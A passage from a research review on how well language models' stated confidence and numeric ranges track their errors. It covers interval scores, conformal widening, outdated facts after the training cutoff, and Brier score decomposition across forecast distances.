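The wording of the reasoning may matter as well as its length. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities after seven open models had reasoned about multiple-choice questions, and related them to the phrases in the reasoning. Confidence tended to be higher after reasoning that contained words such as "option", and lower after phrases about checking for mistakes. Telling the models to avoid the phrases most associated with high confidence lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for six of the seven. But telling them to use those phrases also lowered it for five, so the instruction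 itself may have had more effect than the words.

Models write more when a question is harder, so comparing long answers with short ones can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. Bao and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 and 0.57 between solution length and problem difficulty on two sets of competition problems. An experiment needs to vary the length of reasoning on the same question, include enough questions to measure the slope, and use a model whose confidence isn't already near 100%. Results for right-or-wrong answers may not carry over to numerical ranges, which a model can widen without limit.

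## Numerical ranges compared with the size of the error

When a model gives a number with a range, researchers can compare the number's error with the width of the range, so both of the economists' tests apply almost unchanged. But they have published much more on how often the ranges contain the true value than on how the width changes with the error.

### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage, the share of true values inside the ranges, doesn't penalise ranges for being too wide. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also use the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972. For a range from $l$ to $u$, a true value $y$ and a stated level of $1-\alpha$, the score is

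$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)\,\mathbb{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)\,\mathbb{1}(y>u)$$

Lower scores are better. A 90% range has an α of 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses the true value adds 20 points to the score. If the range runs from 90 to 110 and the true value is 100, the score is 20, the width of the range. If the true value is 115, the score is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120.

The penalty is set so that honest ranges score best on average. Raising the lower end by one unit removes one point for width, but adds 2/α penalty points whenever the true value lies below it. The two effects balance when the true value has a probability of α/2 of falling below the range, which is 5% for a 90% range. The same argument applies to the upper end.

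Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms because questions about millions of people would otherwise affect the score far more than questions about percentages. On a logarithmic scale, a range from 100 to 200 has the same width as one from 1 million to 2 million. The score depends on how accurate the predictions are as well as how suitable the widths are, so a model can score well without ever changing the width of its ranges.

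### Coverage falls on harder questions

For QuantSightBench, published in April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko generated 1,000 questions from news articles about outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. One question is about the silver supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. Another is about the number of deaths officials had confirmed in the Air India crash by October 2025, which was 260. The researchers tested eleven models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main setting, the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% range.

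No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 covered only 61.5%. When the prompt didn't state the level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%. The three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several levels gave wider ranges when asked for 95% instead of 80%, but the ranges were still too narrow, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

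Coverage depended heavily on the size of the answer. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and for several models the second figure was below 50%. Some of the misses on large quantities may be mistakes about units, since answering in thousands when the question asks for millions produces an error of a factor of a thousand. Grouping questions by their true value also puts more underestimates in the top group, because an unexpectedly high outcome is more likely to fall in that group.

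The number of searches doesn't depend on the outcome in this way. Coverage was about 86% when the model had searched once and 65% when it had searched five times. The model decides when to stop searching, so Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that the questions with five searches were harder, not that searching made the forecasts worse. If the ranges had widened in proportion to the errors, coverage would have been the same in both groups. But the figures pool all the models, so part of the drop could come from overconfident models searching more.

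### From coverage to the scale test

The scale test compares squared errors with the stated variance. When a study reports only coverage, one can still estimate the ratio by assuming that the errors are normally distributed and the ranges correctly centred. A 90% range then reaches 1.645 stated standard deviations to each side. If the true standard deviation is $k$ times the stated one, the range reaches only $1.645/k$ true standard deviations, and its coverage is

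$$c = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{k}\right) - 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k^2 = \left(\frac{1.645}{\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)}\right)^2$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-5.4, $c$ is 0.753 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.8765)$ is about 1.158, so $k$ is 1.42 and $k^2$ is 2.0. Its squared errors were about twice its stated variance.

| 90% ranges on QuantSightBench | Coverage | Implied scale ratio |
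|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 3.6 |
| All models, one search | 86% | 1.2 |
| All models, five searches | 65% | 3.1 |

Most of these ratios are similar to or lower than the 2 to 4 that economists estimated for professional forecasts made nearly two years ahead, although the questions are very different.

In the last two rows, $k$ rises from 1.11 with one search to 1.76 with five, so the errors grew by about 1.6 times the factor that the widths did. If the ranges doubled in width, the errors roughly tripled, and the slope of uncertainty on error would be about 0.6. If the ranges didn't widen, the slope would be 0. The average widths for each number of searches would show what the slope is.

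The conversion describes typical errors, so it can greatly understate the true ratio when a few errors are enormous. For example, if one answer in a hundred misses by 20 stated standard deviations, it adds 4 to the average squared error (in units of the stated variance) but lowers coverage by only one percentage point.

### A plot that divides twice by the true value

Qin and Andriushchenko also plot the width of the ranges against the error. They divide both by the true value, so that large quantities don't dominate, and they measure the error from the midpoint of the range. For every model, wider ranges went with larger errors, though the strength of the relation varied considerably. They don't report slopes, so the plot doesn't show whether ranges widened by as much as the errors grew.

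Dividing both the width of the range and the error by the true value can by itself create a positive relation between them. The paper doesn't discuss this problem. Suppose a model gives the same range, 50 to 150, for two questions whose true values are 50 and 150. The midpoint is wrong by 50 both times. After the division, the width is 2 and the error is 1 for the first question, while the width is about 0.67 and the error about 0.33 for the second. The larger relative error now goes with the wider relative range, even though the model gave the same range and missed by the same amount both times.

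| | True value 50 | True value 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 100 | 100 |
| Error from the midpoint | 50 | 50 |
| Width divided by true value | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Error divided by true value | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The model stated the same uncertainty and made the same error in both cases, but the first point lies above and to the right of the second. On logarithmic axes, the line through the two points has the ideal slope of exactly 1.

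Measuring error from the midpoint causes another problem. If a model states a range from 10 to 1,000 and a median of 100, the midpoint is 505. When the true value is 100, the median is exactly right but the midpoint is off by 405. Wide, lopsided ranges therefore tend to come with large midpoint errors. The prompt already asks for a median, so measuring error from the median would need no new data.

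A regression on logarithms avoids both problems:

$$\ln\bigl|\ln y_i - \ln m_i\bigr| = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\bigl(\ln u_i - \ln l_i\bigr) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the stated median. The true value appears only on the left, so it can't affect the measured width. In the example, both ranges have a log width of ln 3, and the regression correctly treats them as equally uncertain. The ideal slope is 1, as in the economists' version. With 1,000 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log widths, the slope's standard error would be about 0.07, small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.8 from 1. The formula works only for positive numbers and nonzero errors, so a few questions would need the squared-error version of the regression.

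The positive trend in the plot may well be real, but a model that never adjusted its ranges to the question's difficulty could also produce one.

### Other evidence on width and error

A study of economics experiments offers better evidence that wide ranges go with less predictable answers. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the treatment effects, with an 80% range for each. The older models were tested on 1,459 results from 36 papers, and the newest, GPT-6 Astra, on 862 results from 21 papers. The papers were first released in 2026, after the models' training data ended.

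Five of the models, including Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, had coverage between 74.7% and 82.9%, while GPT-5.1 had 65.3%. Under the normal conversion, using 1.28 instead of 1.645, the scale ratio is between 0.9 and 1.3 for those five models and about 1.9 for GPT-5.1. Newer models can therefore come close to passing the scale test, at least on this kind of question.

Vivalt then sorted the forecasts into five groups by the width of their ranges, and errors were generally larger in the groups with wider ranges. Width and error are both measured in standard deviations of the outcome, such as income or test scores. That unit doesn't depend on the size of the treatment effect, so the comparison avoids the main problem with QuantSightBench's plot. But Vivalt doesn't publish a slope either. Part of the relation is probably due to differences in the size of the experiments, because small ones give noisier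 results and the prompt included an instruction to allow for this. Widening the ranges for small experiments is correct, but it is easier than recognizing which treatments have unpredictable effects.

The published correlations come from a much smaller set of questions. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation tasks, each repeated 30 times per model. The tasks included estimating the cost of rebuilding the New York subway and the average 2024 share price of an unnamed company, given its earlier prices. The rank correlation between the width of the 90% ranges and the error was 0.57 for GPT-5, 0.51 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini.

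Brenne and Meske report all three correlations as highly significant, counting 240 replies per model. But replies to the same task share most of their error, so there are closer to eight independent cases than 240. A rank correlation over eight cases has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Brenne and Meske acknowledge that the correlations may partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Such correlations would still help someone choose which tasks to check, but they wouldn't show which of several replies to one task is worst. Brenne and Meske also divide both width and error by the true value, which may create some of the correlation.

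In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for whole probability distributions. Their 178 questions concern averages and shares in specific groups, such as the mean weight of American adults with diabetes who meet certain other conditions. They tested older models, including o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. The models' stated standard deviations were a good guide to their errors on health questions, but not reliably so on questions about company finance or salaries.

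Units may explain part of that difference. The health questions cover 14 quantities, including weight and cholesterol. If the correlations use the original units, quantities with large values will have both larger stated standard deviations and larger errors, even if the model can't tell easy questions from hard ones. The salary questions avoid this problem because they all concern one quantity, and the relation was unreliable for them.

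A model can widen its ranges without covering more outcomes. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on forecasting how planned changes to machine learning systems would affect their performance. Adding a written explanation of why the change should work made the model's 80% ranges 21% wider, but coverage went from 51.4% to 49.3%. If the errors were normally distributed and stayed the same size, ranges that much wider should have covered about 60% of outcomes. The ranges may have widened mostly where they already covered the outcome. The forecasts were also slightly less accurate with the explanation, although that difference was within the margin of error.

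In *Argo-Bench* (2026), AI agents analysed a company's data and gave 80% ranges that contained the outcome in 44.8% of 4,553 forecasts. A scoring rule that rewards narrow ranges doesn't explain this overconfidence, because for 96.7% of the well-formed ranges, no other width would have earned a better expected grade if the agent's stated beliefs were right. The agents were underconfident on one harder variant, where 46 of 47 ranges contained the outcome and the typical range was far too wide.

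Ideally, a test of how far ranges widen as a task gets harder would change the difficulty but not the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) makes this possible. The benchmark generates artificial datasets from known causal relationships, then replaces some variables with noisy measurements. The model has to estimate the same effect, but the noise makes this harder. Comparing range widths and errors on clean and noisy versions of the same dataset would show how much the ranges widen for a given increase in error, without mixing in differences of subject or unit.

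### Ranges that leave out the tails

One explanation for narrow ranges is that models draw on only some of the answers to which they assign probability. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this explanation on FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from school science competitions. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$). Models give both ends of the range as whole powers of ten. The main models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small ones that their developers have since replaced.

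The models' 99% confidence ranges contained the true power of ten only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the ranges contained it. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

This makes a model's stated standard deviation hard to determine. Converting the three coverages gives scale ratios of 3.4, 5.7 and 7.9 for the same model and questions. The conversion assumes that a 99% range is meant to be much wider than a 90% one, but the ranges hardly changed with the requested level. Scale ratios are therefore only comparable between models when the ranges have the same stated level.

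Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a full distribution $F$ over possible answers, but in each reply works from a random slice of it containing a share β of the probability. It then reports the ends of a $1-\alpha$ range within that slice. Such a range contains a share

$$\beta\,(1-\alpha)$$

of the full distribution. If $F$ is correct, this is also the coverage. A β of 0.66 gives coverage of 59% at the 90% level, 63% at 95% and 65% at 99%, close to the observed figures. The formula also explains why coverage stops rising, since it can never exceed β.

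The theory implies a remedy, which is to ask the model the same question many times, then take a low percentile of all the lower ends and a high percentile of all the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the right range for any β if the slices are random and $F$ is correct. Their experiments don't test the remedy, and β may differ between questions. If β were smaller on hard questions, the ranges would be too narrow where errors are largest, so the theory explains low coverage but doesn't predict the slope.

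There is some evidence that GPT-4o-mini's distribution was wider than its stated ranges. When Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the token probabilities of its answers, coverage rose to between 85% and 90%. The interval score improved at the 95% and 99% levels but worsened at 90%.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found even lower coverage. Researchers at the University of Zagreb asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about population statistics on personality, health and jobs, and requested 95% ranges. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Under the normal conversion, those figures correspond to scale ratios of about 300 and 11.

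A ratio of 300 casts doubt on the assumption that the ranges are correctly centred. On questions from one American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0% and the true median was 40.3%, which means that many of the ranges were far from the truth. The prompts also asked for a "95% confidence interval". In survey reports, that phrase usually refers to sampling error, which is small in a large survey, so some models may have imitated published intervals instead of stating how unsure they were. Researchers could test this conjecture by asking each model for the range within which it is 95% sure the true figure lies.

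More reasoning didn't consistently improve coverage. Across the reasoning models, the ranges became wider relative to the estimates when the models reasoned more, but coverage didn't change significantly. Unanswered questions complicate this comparison. With the smallest reasoning budget, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions because it used up the budget before replying. On QuantSightBench, with background information but no searches, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% between low and high reasoning effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

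### Why one widening factor doesn't repair the slope

If a model's ranges are too narrow, a user can widen them. Conformal adjustment chooses by how much from past questions with known answers. For *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, the researchers set aside 30% of the answers and divided each error by the width of the model's range:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{u_i - l_i}$$

They sorted these scores and chose the value $\hat{q}$ that about 95% of them didn't exceed. Each new range then runs from $\hat{y} - \hat{q}(u-l)$ to $\hat{y} + \hat{q}(u-l)$.

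The method works because the score for a new question from the same source is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. With 99 past questions and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. The new score has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the cutoff, however the errors are distributed. After the adjustment, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

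The factor $\hat{q}$ was typically between 2 and 5, and the paper concludes that the ranges need to be two to five times as wide. But the formula puts $\hat{q}$ times the old width on each side of the estimate, so the new ranges are four to ten times as wide as the old ones.

Multiplying every range by this factor leaves the slope unchanged, because the ratios between their widths stay the same. Suppose half the questions are easy, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 4, and the model gives the same range for all of them. Conformal adjustment would widen that range to about 5.1 on each side, bringing average coverage to 90%, but coverage would be nearly 100% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones. If four in five questions were hard, average coverage with the same range would fall to 84%.

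*Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) notes that conformal methods guarantee coverage on average over all inputs but can only approximate it for each particular input.

Epstein and colleagues use a different version, which extends every range by the same amount at both ends. It brought coverage close to the stated levels and cut the average interval score of the 99% ranges by 59%. But adding a constant reduces the proportional differences in width. If the ranges for easy and hard questions were too narrow but in the right proportion, with widths of 1 and 4, adding 3 at each end would make them 7 and 10 wide. The slope of error on uncertainty would rise from 1 to about 3.9. Coverage would improve, but the widths would be a worse guide to how much larger the errors are on hard questions.

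Fitting a separate factor for each subject can correct differences between subjects, and the Zagreb researchers did this for each dataset. They recommend using at least 15 past answers for each combination of model and subject, but warn that the correction may not hold for smaller groups within a subject.

A more flexible correction uses the slope $\beta_1$ from the log regression. It raises each stated standard deviation to the power $\beta_1$, then multiplies by a constant. In the earlier example of a model that halves every difference in log uncertainty, the slope is 2, so the correction squares each standard deviation. If the slope is 0, every question gets a range of the same width, because the original widths contained no information about the size of the error.

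## Facts that changed after the model was trained

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, its training cutoff, and later events don't change it until the developer releases a new version. If a company replaces its chief executive a month after the cutoff, the model will keep naming the old one. That answer is now wrong, although the model and the wording of the question haven't changed. The error rate therefore rises over time without the questions looking any harder, and researchers can check whether the model's confidence falls to match.

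How far it should fall depends on how often the fact changes. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, estimate the probability that a post has changed hands since the cutoff as

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t-\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the cutoff, $t$ is the date the question asks about, and $\rho$ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff. For a post that changes hands every four years, $\rho$ is 0.25, and the probability after two years is 39%. A model that was 90% sure of the holder at the cutoff should then state about 55%. To do so it needs to know today's date, which it can only guess if the prompt doesn't include it.

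### Where a model's knowledge ends

A model's training cutoff is less sharp than the single published date suggests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, so only the release date is a safe upper limit. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly from different stages of training. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates the cutoff from the drop in a model's accuracy on financial questions, and puts it at February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers resampled the questions 1,000 times, the date fell within a month of the original estimate in 74% of samples for Claude Haiku 4.5, but in only 38% for Qwen3.5-122B.

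Errors may also increase well before the cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy was lower for newer medical guidelines, declining roughly in a straight line by year with no sharp drop at the cutoff. This may be because recent guidelines appear less often in the training text. But *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months, since their answers don't depend on recent events.

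The answer key can be out of date as well. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) scores five common question sets at 24% to 64% on how outdated their recorded answers are. A model that gives the current answer with high confidence is marked wrong if the key is outdated, so it looks overconfident.

### Five kinds of answer

Elbadry and colleagues avoid this problem by using dated records. They took 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. From these they made 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. A fact counts as changed for a given model if

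$$a(\tau) \neq a(t_{\text{now}})$$

where $a$ is the recorded answer and $t_{\text{now}}$ is 27 April 2026. The same fact can therefore be changed for a model with a 2022 cutoff and unchanged for one with a 2024 cutoff. It doesn't matter for this label whether the model ever learned the old answer.

The examples below come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

| Category | Has the fact changed? | Model's answer | Example |
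|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Right | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (in fact Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (in fact Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (in fact Shapiro) |
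| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the records | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (in fact Jelavić) |

Depending on the model, only 7% to 21% of the wrong answers in the three categories for changed facts named the person who held the post at the cutoff. Between 52% and 86% matched nobody in the records, although gaps in Wikidata may explain some of these.

### Confidence measures and a trained probe

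The six models come from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families and have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. All are small and old by current standards. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of confidence could distinguish changed facts from unchanged ones. One measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Others were based on how much repeated answers differed in meaning, or on signs of truthfulness or uncertainty in the model's internal activity. The measures' average AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56, little better than guessing.

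Elbadry and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect whether a fact had changed. The probe takes the numbers in one layer as the model begins its answer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights on 80% of the facts and tested them on the rest.

The probe could have relied on the year in the question, because questions about changed facts mostly concern years after the cutoff. Its AUROC was 0.94–0.98 with all years included, but fell to 0.80–0.93 when Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested it only on questions about years after each model's cutoff. The comparison with the confidence measures uses these post-cutoff questions.

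A model can't contain information about changes that happened after its training ended, so the probe must be detecting signs that a change was likely. One such sign is how often the holder of a post changes. The formula for $s$, which uses nothing from inside the model, reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff. That was better than every confidence measure but below the probe's 0.91 on the same questions. The probe also worked better on facts that often appear alongside dates in a large public collection of text.

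Elbadry and colleagues tested whether the signal depends on the model and not just on the question. They gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' training cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. That figure may be too high, because one pair shared 985 questions, more than a fifth of the dataset, and many of those labels were probably in the probes' training data.

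Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. The direction for change was almost perpendicular to those for correctness and uncertainty, with absolute cosines of at most 0.09. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. A better test is to remove the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activity and retrain the change probe. This changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.002, so the probe doesn't depend on those two directions.

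Elbadry and colleagues also simulated a system that can look up only 20% of its answers. Choosing those answers at random would catch 20% of the outdated facts. Choosing them by first-token entropy caught 45%, by the formula 49%, and by the probe 63%. Using a probe for correctness, trained in the same way, caught only 29%.

### What the near-chance scores mean

These AUROC scores measure how well a signal separates changed facts from unchanged ones. They don't establish that the models' confidence stays the same when their answers become outdated, because the models were often wrong about both kinds of fact. According to the paper's counts, only 8% to 24% of their classified answers about unchanged facts were right.

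Suppose a signal revealed perfectly whether each answer was right, and nothing else. If a model gets every changed fact wrong and a share $a$ of the unchanged ones right, the signal's AUROC for detecting change is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

because wrong answers about unchanged facts tie with those about changed ones. With $a$ between 0.08 and 0.24, even this perfect error detector would score only 0.54 to 0.62. The confidence measures could therefore score close to chance and still track errors fairly well.

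The paper's figures leave some doubt about this. The counts cover all years, but the AUROCs cover only years after the cutoff. The accuracies in the simulation also imply that the models were right about 65% of the time before checking, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. If 65% of the answers about unchanged facts were right, a perfect error detector would reach an AUROC of about 0.82, and scores near 0.5 would be a serious failure.

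In the paper, 31% of the stale-recall answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, which means a check based on entropy would have rated these outdated names safer than a typical correct answer. The figure would have been about 50% if the models had been equally sure of outdated and correct names, so they were somewhat less sure of the outdated ones.

None of this measures percentages that the models state in words. The closest method in the study, from Kadavath and colleagues, has the model judge whether its own answer is true. In a separate simulation with four of the models, checking the 20% of answers that this method rated most doubtful found 32% of the errors caused by outdated facts, compared with 66% for the probe.

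The models seem to carry a signal about outdated facts that their usual confidence measures mostly miss. But researchers found it with a probe, a set of weights fitted to labels that the models never saw, so the result doesn't show that a model could put the signal into words. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the models store the information but don't use it when they answer. Their evidence is that removing a related direction changed few answers, and none of the 300 they tested on Llama-2. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the probe's, so the experiment doesn't show how removing the probe's signal would affect the answers.

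### Claims of knowledge, quarter by quarter

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, followed models' claims about their own knowledge over time. They used 2,226 American economic facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. One question, about inflation in June 2023, offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. In one version, the model only picks a value. In another, each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess.

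Qian and colleagues measured accuracy only on the Federal Reserve's decisions and on numerical facts that a model would get wrong by repeating last month's figure. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time on these questions. They put the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy was above the midpoint between chance and its level for 2015 to 2020. They put the end of its claims at the point where these fall below half of their level for those years.

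| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Answers "don't know", before and after knowledge ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | 46%, 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | 57%, 96% |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | 60%, 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | 22%, 78% |

All four models said much more often that they didn't know about quarters after their knowledge ended. GPT-5's increase began in the right quarter. Llama-3.3-70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters too long, and the gap was still six or seven quarters when Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds. GPT-4o's gap is less certain because it grew from one quarter to six with the lower thresholds.

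Among the facts GPT-5 marked as unknown, it chose the right value for 75% before the boundary and 33% afterwards. The error rate for facts with this same label therefore rose by 42 percentage points. The yes-or-no format couldn't distinguish a good hunch from a blind guess, though a stated percentage might have.

Claims of prior knowledge also depend on the date in the prompt. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict each value, it claimed prior knowledge in 39% of its answers. Telling it to answer as if the date were just before the period in question cut this to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The instruction encourages role-play, so the drop isn't necessarily a failure of self-knowledge, but it does show that a model can stop claiming to know facts and still give them about as accurately.

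### Percentages for events after the cutoff

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions to fourteen models in August 2026, including 750 about events after the models' cutoffs. The models, which included Claude 5 Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini, had to answer without web search or extended reasoning and state their confidence from 0 to 100 after each reply. Only 4.8% of the replies about events after their cutoffs were both correct and unqualified.

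The main calibration results combine questions about events after the cutoff with others about invented entities, obscure facts and values missing from a document. Current models evidently differ a great deal on such questions, with expected calibration error for answers given without hedging ranging from 0.14 for Claude 5 Sonnet to 0.74 for Gemma 4 31B. The study has no matching questions about events before the cutoff, so it can't show how far each model's confidence fell on later events.

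Refusals can also distort measurements of confidence. The prompt told models to state a confidence of 0 if they declined to answer, and they did so in 7% to 80% of their refusals, depending on the model. Some Claude models often gave figures such as 95% to 98%, which probably expressed confidence in the decision to decline. Including these figures in an average would make a model that often declines look confident about events it has no information on.

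In a small check in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model rated its confidence at 1 out of 5 for eight events after its cutoff and 4 for twelve earlier ones. However, the researchers sorted the events by the model's own replies, so the ratings can't independently confirm that confidence fell when accuracy did. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* leaves out claims whose truth changes over time. A direct test would be to ask a model for its confidence as a percentage on facts like those of Qian and colleagues, then compare those percentages with its accuracy in each quarter.

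### Models that can search

Web search lets a model find out that a fact has changed. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in experiments updated in August 2026. On 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, the models chose to search 88% to 94% of the time. They got 61% to 71% of the questions right, but none without a search.

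GPT-5-mini also searched on 78% of questions about fixed, older facts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87%. Haiku's rate was only four percentage points higher on facts that had changed. The models' high search rate on changed facts therefore doesn't show that they distinguished those facts from fixed ones.

Kale recorded stated confidence only for the older facts. It concludes that search makes models overconfident, but the published figures don't support this. With search, GPT-5-mini answered 85% of the questions about older facts correctly, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 15 points. Its reported calibration error is 0.27, or 27 points, which overconfidence alone can't produce.

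*BrowseConf* (2025) found clearer overconfidence in search agents working on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web search questions. At best, only 53% of the answers given with 90% to 94% confidence were right. Confidence still helped to rank the answers, since almost none of those given with less than 70% confidence were right. However, these questions are difficult because the information is hard to find, not because it has changed since training.

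## Forecasts of future events at different distances

A model can't recall the answer to a question about a future event, so it has to state the probability that the event will happen. Without information specific to that event, the best estimate is the base rate, the share of similar events that happen. If governors seeking re-election win 80% of the time, a forecast made three years before the vote should be close to 80%. By the night before, polls can justify a forecast of 97% or 30%.

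A model's probabilities should be closer to the base rate, on average, when an event is further off or harder to predict. If its probabilities for distant events are as extreme as those for next week's, the model is probably overconfident about the distant ones, as economists were when they forecast growth nearly two years ahead. In a yes-or-no forecast, stated confidence is the larger of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a forecast of 20% means 80% confidence in "no".

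### Splitting the Brier score

Studies of forecasting mostly report the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. Put all forecasts with the same probability $p_k$ into one group of size $n_k$. Let $\bar{o}_k$ be the share of events in that group that happened, and $\bar{o}$ the share over all $n$ forecasts. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

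The first term is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which is large if the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The third is the variance of the outcomes, which doesn't depend on the forecasts. A forecaster who always states the base rate has no calibration error and no resolution, so their score equals the third term. A model scores better than this forecaster only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

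Suppose a model gives 80% to half of its questions and 20% to the other half, whether the events are a week or six months away.

| Events | Happened after 80% | Happened after 20% | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week | 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| In six months | 70% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Both together | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

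The model is perfectly calibrated overall only because its underconfidence about next week cancels its overconfidence about events six months away. Its error rate triples with distance while its stated uncertainty stays at 20%, so the slope of uncertainty on error is 0. Correcting this would barely change the average Brier score. A model that stated 90% and 10% for next week, and 70% and 30% for six months, would score 0.15 instead of 0.16.

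The rise in Brier score from 0.10 to 0.22 does not reflect worse calibration either, since the calibration error is the same at both distances. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that comparing raw Brier scores across distances mixes a forecaster's skill with how predictable the events are.

### Events from before and after training

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, calculated the split for real forecasts in September 2026. They took 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and gave six models only the question, with no search. They didn't sort the forecasts by distance or confidence. They did compare events that resolved before 2025 with events that resolved after June 2025, most of which the models could not have read about. For Claude Opus, the results were:

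| | Before 2025 | After June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Variance of outcomes | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

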